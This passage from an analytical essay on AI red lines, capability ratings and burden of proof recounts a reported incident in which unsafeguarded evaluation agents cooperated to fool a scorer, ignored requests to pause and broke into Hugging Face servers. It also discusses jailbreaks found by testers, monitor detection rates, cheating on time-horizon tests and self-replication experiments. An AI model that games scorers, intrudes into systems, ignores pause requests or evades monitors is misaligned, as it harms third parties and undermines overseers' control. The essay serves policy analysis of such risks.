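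OpenAI stresses that the agents ran without the protections around its public products. It later built a test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is good reason to think that the Sol that customers used was much less dangerous than the agents in the evaluation. But OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and it called some of these experiments preliminary. The protections also make a model less likely to attempt an attack, while a rating of High or Critical describes its ability to carry one out.

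In this case, the evaluation itself caused the harm. Reducing safeguards makes a capability test more sensitive, but a developer can then cause an accident while checking whether a model is below the red line.

### Rating a model and rating a group of agents

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold in terms of "a tool-augmented model". In the July test, Sol could pursue many lines of work at once, but it did not have a stronger model's discoveries to build on. At Hugging Face, agents from two models shared tools, credentials and results. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and some agents assigned work to others.

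A simple calculation shows why sharing matters so much. Suppose an attack requires *k* separate discoveries, and an agent has probability *p* of making any one of them. If the discoveries are independent, an agent working alone completes the attack with probability

*p*ᵏ

If *N* agents share everything they find, each discovery has to be made only once in the whole group. The probability that the group completes the attack is

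(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)ᵏ

If an attack needs five discoveries and a given agent has a 1% chance of making each one, a lone agent has a one in ten billion chance of completing the attack. With 700 agents that do not communicate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 14 million. If the same 700 agents share their discoveries, the chance is 99.6%.

Real agents would do worse than this, because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places and groups waste effort. At Hugging Face, some agents blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. But even if 700 similar agents did only as well as 50 independent ones, the group in this example would have about a 1% chance of success, a hundred million times that of a single agent.

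Wijk and colleagues judged that the group of agents in the incident reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Most of these milestones were in the effort to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that others could learn from the result. A lone agent could not have done this, because the failed experiment would have ended its run.

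Nobody has compared the group with a lone agent in a controlled experiment, though. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts. They warned that these agents made mistakes and might have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues said they had noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

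If groups can do much more than their members, a developer needs to test the largest groups it intends to run, including any stronger internal models that might join them. It can't test every combination, since ten models form 45 possible pairs even without varying the number of copies or the tools. The developer could instead keep agents apart, but then the rating would depend on isolation, which failed in July.

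### What OpenAI underestimated

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning and used it on much of its internal work, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

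A low estimate of a model's ability can therefore make the model more dangerous, because the developer monitors it less and its misconduct has longer to develop. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system benefited from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. An earlier, weaker version could still have caught something, but OpenAI was not running one.

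Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the ability should not have been a surprise, because benchmarks and expert assessments had already indicated that the best models, with safeguards disabled, could carry out an attack like this. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos were far above the previous trend. The article concedes that the details would have been hard to predict. It appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when it was easier to see which results mattered, but the results themselves were older than the disclosure.

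Epoch AI cited the tests by AISI and Irregular as signs that an attack like the one on Hugging Face was possible. OpenAI's own card included results from the same testers alongside a rating below Critical. Epoch AI and OpenAI can both be right, because a model may be able to take part in a serious attack on a real company without being able to attack "many" critical systems at "all severity levels". More than a year earlier, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as "extremely high".

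On this reading, the case is mainly an example of harm below the red line. The damage was also far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm, but Hugging Face still had to deal with intruders on 41 servers.

### How far one case goes

The Hugging Face attack shows that a developer can have a system that can break into a defended company without human direction, even when all the developer's released models are rated below Critical. Because this is a single case, it cannot show how often a rating below Critical gives false reassurance.

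One reason is that the case became famous because of the break-in. Suppose someone is 80% confident that developers' ratings are sound, and expects a serious incident to follow 5% of ratings if they are sound and 30% if they are not. If they had picked one model in advance and an incident followed, their confidence should drop to 40%. If they know only that at least one incident occurred among 20 rated models, it should drop only to 72%, since at least one was likely in either case. If they learned that exactly one had occurred, their confidence should rise above 99%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the number of models that had no incident.

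Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web reports that three Claude models were involved and attributes their access to misconfigured evaluations. These incidents make it less likely that the problem was specific to OpenAI. To estimate a failure rate, however, researchers would need to know how many comparable evaluations ended without a break-in, what rating each model had at the time, and how many intrusions have gone unnoticed.

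## Who has to prove what

Records and tests often leave doubt about whether a system is below the line. Step 4 of the argument treats the system as safe unless somebody shows that it has crossed the line, so any doubt favours the developer. This is a rule about the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the question.

### Three questions about proof

"Burden of proof" can refer to who must produce evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, or how strong the evidence has to be. The answers to these questions vary between familiar procedures.

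| | Who must produce evidence | Who loses if it is inconclusive | How strong it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Mainly the prosecution | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Lawsuit over an injury | Mainly the injured person | The injured person | More likely than not |
| Approval of a new medicine in the United States | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Adequate safety tests and well-controlled trials of whether it works |

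The law can require one party to produce evidence but make the other party lose if that evidence is inconclusive. In England, a defendant who claims self-defence has to point to some evidence of it, but the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, an AI law could require developers to test their models and publish the results, yet let them go ahead when the results are unclear.

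Under a rule-in standard, a system counts as below the red line until someone shows that it is over the line. Under a rule-out standard, it counts as over the line until its developer shows that it is below.

The choice between a rule-in and a rule-out standard can decide whether a system counts as over the imagined red line at a time horizon of 100 hours. With cheating attempts left out, METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Under a rule-in standard, an objector would have to show that the horizon was longer than 100 hours. The interval starts at 13, so the objector could not show this, and Sol would count as below the line. Under a rule-out standard, the same evidence would put Sol over the line, because OpenAI would have to show that the horizon was shorter than 100 hours and could not do so with an interval that extends to 11,400.

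### How much doubt is acceptable

The strength of evidence a regulator should demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *P* be the probability that a system is over the line, given all the evidence. Let *H* be the expected harm from wrongly treating it as below the line, and *B* the cost of wrongly treating it as over. Restricting the system is the better choice if

*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *B*

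which is the same as

*P* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If failing to restrict a system that is over the line is as bad as restricting one needlessly, the regulator should restrict a system only when it is more likely than not to be over the line. If that failure is 99 times as bad, the regulator should restrict the system when the probability that it is over the line exceeds 1%.

The model in the earlier example had a 20% chance of being over the line, which fell to 9.5% after it passed a test with a sensitivity of 60%. A regulator with a cut-off of 50% would treat it as below the line, while one with a cut-off of 1% would treat it as over. To get the chance under 1%, the model would need to pass a test with a sensitivity of about 96% and the same 5% rate of false alarms.

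These cut-offs also affect how hard developers look for problems. With a cut-off of 50%, the developer in this example could skip testing, since the chance was only 20% to begin with and a good test could only hurt its position. With a cut-off of 1%, a weak test would barely help, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better one.

*B* depends on what happens to a system that counts as over the line. Permanently banning a useful product by mistake does much more harm than requiring a few extra safeguards. A demanding rule-out standard is therefore easier to justify when failing it leads to safeguards or a short delay than when it leads to a ban.

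### How a red line can favour the developer

Without a red line, a critic can object to an AI system on any ground, such as poor security, unexplained behaviour or a history of near misses. Once governments agree on a line, a developer can answer each objection by pointing out that the system has not crossed it. The critic then has to prove that it has, usually without access to the model, the tests or the usage data, which the developer holds.

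The Hugging Face break-in shows how large this disadvantage can be. Even Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and outsiders who suspected that the model was Critical could not test whether it was.

Voluntary disclosure only partly closes the gap. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They could find evidence that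 a developer would have left out, but somebody still has to decide what happens when that evidence is inconclusive.

The argument is limited, because a red line stops a government from acting on other grounds only if the law makes crossing it the sole reason for intervening, or if officials come to treat it that way.

### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic drafted a federal bill that came close to writing such a limit into American law. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological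 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft did require evidence from the developer's side. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and practices, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

But to block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

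This is a rule-in standard with a high bar. If the evidence is inconclusive, the department loses and the model stays on the market, even though the developer's evaluators supply much of that evidence.

How much has to be proved depends on what "imminent" means. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that kills more than 50 people. That is 50 times the rate that Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed to treat as intolerable for an industrial site. But the accident would most likely be decades away, so a court could reasonably decide that it was not imminent.

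Anthropic had proposed something stronger in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives the condition for blocking as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which need not be imminent. The June framework would also have required developers to test their models, publish summaries and have an independent evaluator review the findings, according to Quartz (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the framework to the testing regime for aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. A proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier did not let the evaluator block anything.

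The quality of the evidence matters more when the government has to make the case. Hashim notes that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, provides for standards and licensing. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A lenient auditor would leave the Commerce Department with little evidence to take to court. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only way to see inside it.

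Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse by applying "a meaningful standard". He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when needed. He also said that the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place and that its harm thresholds came from existing Californian law.

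The worry about abuse is serious because a rule-out standard lets officials stop a company they dislike by never being satisfied with its evidence. Hashim is very critical of the draft, but sees it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted.

One way to reduce this danger without leaving the public exposed is to use different standards of proof at different stages. Cimino compared the proposed court procedure to how the United States handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace law lets the government get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer, and wanted the same for AI, with the halt first and the argument afterwards. A two-week halt harms a developer much less than a permanent ban, so a court could order the halt on weaker evidence and require a stronger case before extending it.

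Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the draft's wording on state laws and that it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

### Russell's case for putting the burden on developers

In his essay *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, Stuart Russell argues that red lines should move the burden of proof towards developers. A sceptical blog post, *Red Lines* (2025), reproduces the essay with added comments. Russell wants regulation to put "the onus on developers to demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe", and he asked for the same thing in a written statement to US senators.

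That demand is hard to meet because nobody can define "safe" for a system that does almost anything. Russell told reporters in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down what safety means, but that people can write down some things they definitely don't want (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). A red line therefore gives the developer a definite claim to establish. Engineers can try to prove that a system will never do the forbidden thing, whatever input it receives, or look for an input that makes it fail. A regulator can question the assumptions behind the proof, and a monitoring system can check the claim after release.

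Russell adds that the forbidden behaviour should be obviously unacceptable to an ordinary person. People would then accept that the developer has to demonstrate compliance, and politicians would find it easier to pass the law.

His model is nuclear power. Regulators define physical states such as "core damage", and the operator has to show that the expected time before the plant reaches one of them exceeds a required minimum. The operator uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to such a state, with a probability for each. If the calculation assumes that two tubes fail independently, the regulator can ask whether the same company made both.

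Russell does not think current methods can meet such a standard. Training on human feedback makes unacceptable answers rarer, but it does not let developers say with high confidence that they will not occur. He hopes the requirement would force developers to get better at safety engineering. For the same reason, he prefers red lines that a simple output filter could not enforce.

The blogger calls the idea of such a proof nonsense, because a regulator would stop following it after a dozen pages and an algorithm might miss the situations that matter. The blogger's example is formation flying, which nobody had thought of as dangerous. Three military helicopters were flying in formation near Darwin when the middle one drifted out of position in a rain shower. Its crew died when the pilot rolled away to avoid the aircraft below.

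The rain shower example shows that a proof covers only the situations its writers considered. But a government or an outside critic is no more likely to think of the rain shower, and usually knows the system less well. A rule-out standard makes the developer look for unknown dangers and keeps the system off the market while that search is plainly inadequate, though some dangers may still be missed.

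A red line can put the burden of proof on either the regulator or the developer. A law that says "No breaking into computer systems" could let a regulator withdraw a system after proving a break-in, or it could forbid anyone to release a system without first showing that break-ins are sufficiently unlikely. People who fear that red lines protect developers have the first version in mind, and Russell has the second. The Beijing scientists also wanted the second, since they asked developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

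A rule-in standard often makes sense for red lines on uses. Police who accuse a shop owner of illegal facial recognition should have to prove it. The case for a rule-out standard is stronger for red lines on an advanced system's behaviour and capabilities, because the developer knows far more about the system than anyone else and a mistake could be irreversible.

Step 4 therefore fails unless the law has a rule-in standard. Even then, "below the line" is only a legal status. It does not establish that the system is safe, much as an acquittal does not establish that the defendant is innocent.

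### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic applied a rule-out standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, defined increasingly strict sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

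Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the ability, as it had for all its earlier models. It added filters aimed at a narrow range of questions about such weapons and strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability.

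The precaution was fairly cheap because Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 with the safeguards in place. If the only alternative had been to withhold its best model, the company would have had a much stronger incentive to find the evidence reassuring.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which made doubt about a model's safety less likely to hold back its development. Under the earlier versions, the company promised not to train or release more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. Under the new version, it no longer promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and committed to publishing regular reports on the overall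 risk from its models.

Anthropic's own policy still requires it to produce evidence, and an overall risk report can cover dangers that a single threshold misses. But doubt about whether safeguards are adequate no longer leads automatically to a halt. Anthropic's leaders have to weigh that doubt along with what their competitors are doing.

### Safety cases

If developers have to show that a system is below the line, regulators need a format for the argument. Many dangerous industries use a safety case, which the British Ministry of Defence, cited in the World Economic Forum article, defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use safety cases to decide whether to release a model and to explain how they applied the more subjective parts of their own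 policies. Such explanations would be useful for a rule like OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Once the developer has written out each step, outsiders can also see where the argument is weak.

Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an advanced AI system:

- **Inability.** The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
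- **Control.** The system might be able to, but monitoring and other restrictions would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause a catastrophe despite the restrictions, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that are themselves credible judge the system to be safe.

A claim that a system is below a capability threshold is an inability argument. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues, some of them at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways the system could contribute to serious harm. For each, it identifies what an attacker would need the system to do and chooses proxy tasks to test that ability. It then shows that the system fails the tasks and that the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed.

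If a proxy task is clearly easier than the real attack, failing it is good evidence that the system could not carry out the attack. Failure proves little if the task is harder or requires different skills. A developer making an inability argument has to defend its choice of proxy tasks explicitly, whereas a report that lists only test scores can leave that defense out.

Inability arguments also work only for a limited time. OpenAI could no longer make one for Astra once it could not rule out Critical ability, weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. Its case for release therefore had to depend on safeguards and restricted access.

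A safety case can still be a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger. A rule-out standard gives little protection if the developer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and the regulator does not challenge it.

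### Evidence duties in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts much of the burden of proof on developers. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must identify serious risks, decide in advance what level of each is acceptable, and go ahead only if their assessment finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and says what conditions would invalidate their reasoning.

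That last requirement is useful because it makes the developer state what would prove it wrong. The EU's approach also covers a broader range of risks than US bills do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by an American research institute, finds that US bills generally define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or damage above $1 billion, while the EU's approach includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

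The code still differs considerably from Russell's proposal because the developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval before release. If the evidence is ambiguous, the developer makes the first decision. The European Commission can then ask for more information, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal.

### Why obeying the law does not disprove negligence

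American courts generally hold that someone who obeyed a safety law can still have been careless. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, states that compliance with a statute does not prevent a finding of negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. In many states, though, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is enough to establish negligence. By the same reasoning, staying below an AI red line does not rule out fault, even though crossing one can prove it.

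Courts follow this rule because legislators usually write safety laws as minimum requirements and cannot foresee every situation. A law might require a warning sign at every railway crossing, but a busy crossing in a foggy valley may need a gate. Laws also go out of date, and a company may know about a danger that legislators did not. This last reason applies strongly to an AI developer that has seen signs of danger in its own tests.

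The rule has exceptions. If nothing about the situation is unusual, a court may decide that following the statute was enough. A legislature can also make compliance a defence, and federal law sometimes overrides claims under state law.

Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show when that happens. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed an injured patient to sue over a pacemaker that the manufacturer had put on the market by showing that it was substantially equivalent to an existing device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a patient's state-law claims were blocked because the device had gone through a full federal review, in which the manufacturer had to provide reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective. Federal approval protected the manufacturer from these claims when the process had required evidence of safety, but not when it had mainly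 required similarity to an older product.

Even where compliance is no defence, the injured person still has to prove their case. An article in Noema magazine argues that AI developers are liable under current law only if they omitted a well-established precaution and the plaintiff can prove that it would have prevented the injury. A developer that did all the standard testing would probably not be liable if someone later got around the model's safeguards. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, discusses alternatives, including strict liability, under which an injured person has to prove that the developer's system caused the harm but not that the developer was careless.

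Amodei supports keeping the general rule for AI. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Cimino had made a similar point about the October draft, which would have preserved liability under state common law. But Hashim reports that the draft would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Victims could still have sued after a disaster, but compensation is a poor remedy when a disaster kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company that caused it.

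### "Nobody can prove a negative"

A rule-out standard does not require certainty. Developers would be right to call it impossible to meet if it did, because nobody can prove that a system will never do something. Amodei observes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", and the same is true of aircraft and power stations.

Safety regulators instead ask for a limit on the probability of failure. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) gives an aviation example: some failures must not be expected to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Russell asks for the same kind of limit for AI. According to a column by Tanit Koch in *The New World*, he wants developers to demonstrate that the risk of losing control of a system is below a strictly defined threshold, and compares this to accepting a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown. NDTV reports that he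 has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

Observation alone could not support a limit as low as one in a million per year, because the rule of three would require three million years of operation without a crossing. Nuclear operators reach such figures by combining the failure rates of separate parts, which engineers can measure more quickly.

Suppose that a dangerous request causes harm only if it gets past three safeguards: the model's own refusals, an automatic filter and a human reviewer. If each misses one dangerous request in 100, and they fail independently, all three miss one in a million:

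0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

But suppose that one request in 1,000 uses a disguise that fools all three. The true rate is then at least one in 1,000, a thousand times the first estimate. The calculation is still useful because it shows the regulator which assumption to challenge. Testers can look for disguises that work against every safeguard at once, and the developer can add a safeguard that works differently.

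This method will be much harder to apply to the model's own behaviour. Engineers know how a pipe fails and can measure how often, but nobody has a comparable account of how a language model might come to deceive its developers. For some red lines, perhaps no developer can currently show that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in a million. A rule-out standard at that level would then amount to a ban until the science improves. People who support such a standard should admit this and defend the ban, or accept a higher limit and explain why the benefits justify the extra risk.

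## How compliance is presented to the public

Most people don't read the evidence behind a compliance claim. They are more likely to see a sentence from a summary, or a headline based on it, so the wording of that sentence affects how safe they think the system is.

### What listeners add to a claim

People routinely infer more than a speaker literally says. The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is giving them the information they need. If a friend tells you that some of the guests have arrived, you will think that others haven't, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had.

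Suppose a developer announces, in a discussion of safety, that its model did not cross a red line in testing. This suggests that the test could have detected a crossing and that a crossing is the main thing to worry about. Many listeners will conclude that the model is safe. The announcement could be true and still mislead them, because the test may have been useless.

### The summary of the GPT-5.6 card

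OpenAI opens the GPT-5.6 system card with a short introduction and a list of the six most important things to know. Much of the reassurance comes from the statements that the models "do not reach our risk framework's highest level (Critical)" and that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

| Words in the summary | What OpenAI had established | What a reader might conclude |
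|---|---|---|
| "do not reach" | Sol completed no Critical-level attack in OpenAI's tests | The models are unable to do it |
| "our risk framework's highest level" | OpenAI wrote the scale and placed its own models on it | The models passed an independent standard |
| "sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable | The risk is as small as possible |
| "the associated risks" | The judgement covers severe harm through biology, chemistry and hacking | The judgement covers every serious risk |

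The words "do not reach" are stronger than OpenAI's conclusion later in the card, where it treats its main hacking test as "evidence against classifying it as Critical". "Sufficiently minimize" is an odd phrase, because minimising a risk normally means making it as small as possible, while reducing it sufficiently means making it small enough to meet a standard, which here OpenAI sets. Its Safety Advisory Group relied on an internal report about the safeguards, which the card only summarises because some details could help attackers. Readers can see many test results but can't fully check OpenAI's judgement.

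The body of the card contains several caveats, most of which are missing from the six points.

| Caveat in the body of the card | In the six-point list? |
|---|---|
| The tests show a minimum of what the models can do, and longer runs, further training or better scaffolds could reveal more | No |
| AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing and expects to find more | No |
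| The monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk hacking cases in a deliberately difficult set | No |
| METR could not obtain a robust estimate of Sol's time horizon | No |
| Sol's responses to dangerous biology requests were slightly less safe than GPT-5.5's | No |
| The models go beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 | Yes |

The summary list omits AISI's finding, which bears directly on whether the safeguards are sufficient. AISI often developed a universal jailbreak within hours, meaning a technique that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. The jailbroken model seemed to remain just as good at public hacking benchmarks. The list does mention that outside testers looked for gaps and that OpenAI fixes the jailbreaks people report. It also gives the computing time OpenAI spent on its own search, a measure of effort equivalent to more than 700,000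 hours on one high-end AI chip.

In OpenAI's defence, AISI had advantages that real attackers lack. It could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and see immediately whether the classifiers had flagged an attempt. OpenAI also worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search at first succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and on none after further fixes. These are good reasons to think the safeguards had improved, but they would have been more informative if the summary had presented them alongside AISI's result.

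Caveats can also disappear when one organisation summarises another's work. OpenAI's account of METR's evaluation kept the most important caveat, that METR did not consider its measurement robust. It left out METR's three very different estimates and OpenAI's right to review METR's report before publication. It also suggested a fairly charitable explanation for Sol's cheating, that the model might have become more persistent and better at following instructions. The omitted details are in METR's report, which OpenAI's account links to.

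### Green, yellow and red zones in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* made a much broader claim in July 2025. The laboratory had written the underlying framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that also ran the biological and chemical tests. The researchers sorted models into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine release with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red-zone model should not be developed or released further until its developer has dealt with the risk.

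The abstract places "all recent frontier AI models" in the green and yellow zones, "without crossing red lines". Almost every part of that claim is broader than the evidence.

"All recent frontier AI models" refers to 18 models that the researchers selected. Some were much too small to be at the frontier, and several companies' strongest models were missing. The researchers tested OpenAI's o4-mini but not o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, for which Anthropic had just activated stricter safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous abilities. The introduction uses the more accurate phrase "all assessed models".

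The placement in green and yellow zones suggests more certainty than the researchers had. For biology and chemistry, they could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and they wanted more detailed work before saying more. They assigned no zones for collusion between AI agents, one of the seven risks they studied. The statement about red lines doesn't cover their simulation of fraud on a social platform, in which ten malicious agents built on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of 100 simulated users when they could cooperate and 17% when they could not.

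"Without crossing red lines" is the weakest part of the claim. The researchers tested self-replication by putting an AI agent in a simulated computing cluster, where it could deploy copies of itself to handle heavy demand. The agent built on Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded in every trial and always made more copies than the task needed. The red line, however, was unauthorised replication on a scale that causes "widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure". The researchers acknowledged that current sandboxed benchmarks could not evaluate this, and that doing so would take large, realistic simulations and the judgement of security experts.

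A test that can't flag any model over the line has a sensitivity of zero. If it also raises no false alarms, every model passes, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the model is over the line. For self-replication, "no model crossed the red line" therefore meant only that no such disaster had happened, which people knew without the tests.

The abstract also differs from the body of the paper on the yellow zone. It reports that most models were in the green zone for self-replication, except for certain reasoning models. But the section on self-replication names Qwen-2.5-72B, which the researchers list as a standard model, among those below the safety score that triggers a warning. The same section reports that models with explicit reasoning tended to replicate more cautiously. The abstract also reports that no model crossed the yellow line for "uncontrolled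 AI R&D", but the experiment looked for models that secretly pursue a different goal from the one their developers set. The closing discussion lists the ability to automate research among those not yet assessed.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also acknowledged that its researchers might not have elicited the models' full abilities, that its thresholds were preliminary, and that its findings could quickly become outdated. In the introduction, it highlighted the worrying trend that newer models scored worse on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion.

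Press coverage did not always lead with the study's reassuring result, that no system had crossed a red line. When Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered the study in his newsletter, Import AI, in July 2025, he led with how closely the Chinese findings resembled Western ones and how capable AI systems had become. Clark writes for readers who follow AI research closely, so this is weak evidence of how a general newspaper would have presented the same abstract.

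A later version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five risks and puts more emphasis on reducing them. Its abstract no longer includes an overall verdict on red lines. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered the new version of a risk monitoring platform that Concordia had launched in July. The newsletter reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, so anyone still relying on the 2025 summary would have had outdated information.

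### What people read into approval

Drug approval offers some evidence of how the public understands official-sounding assurances. In *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), an online experiment with 2,944 American adults, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found that 39% of participants believed the Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are false. Approval means that regulators judged a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks, and some approved drugs help only a little or have dangerous side effects.

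The researchers then asked participants to choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. One group got no further explanation. A second read a short note that a drug which improves a test result doesn't always improve patients' health, and a third read the same note with advice on which kind of drug to ask for. In the first group, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% in each of the other two.

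They repeated the experiment with two heartburn drugs, one new and one approved eight years earlier. Of the participants given no explanation, 34% chose the older drug, compared with 53% of those who read that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe. As before, adding advice made no difference. Both explanations have close parallels in AI, since a score on a proxy task is different from real danger and a new model has no track record.

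People can also misunderstand a threshold when their own homes are at stake. In the United States, land behind a levee built to withstand a "100-year flood" can count as outside the official floodplain. Such a flood has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, or about 26% over a 30-year mortgage. For *Flood Risk Perception in Lands "Protected" by 100-Year Levees* (2012), Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf surveyed residents of a new development in Stockton, California, that was behind levees and officially outside the floodplain. About 70% of respondents had a university degree, but the residents generally did not understand their flood risk.

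In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels certifying that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

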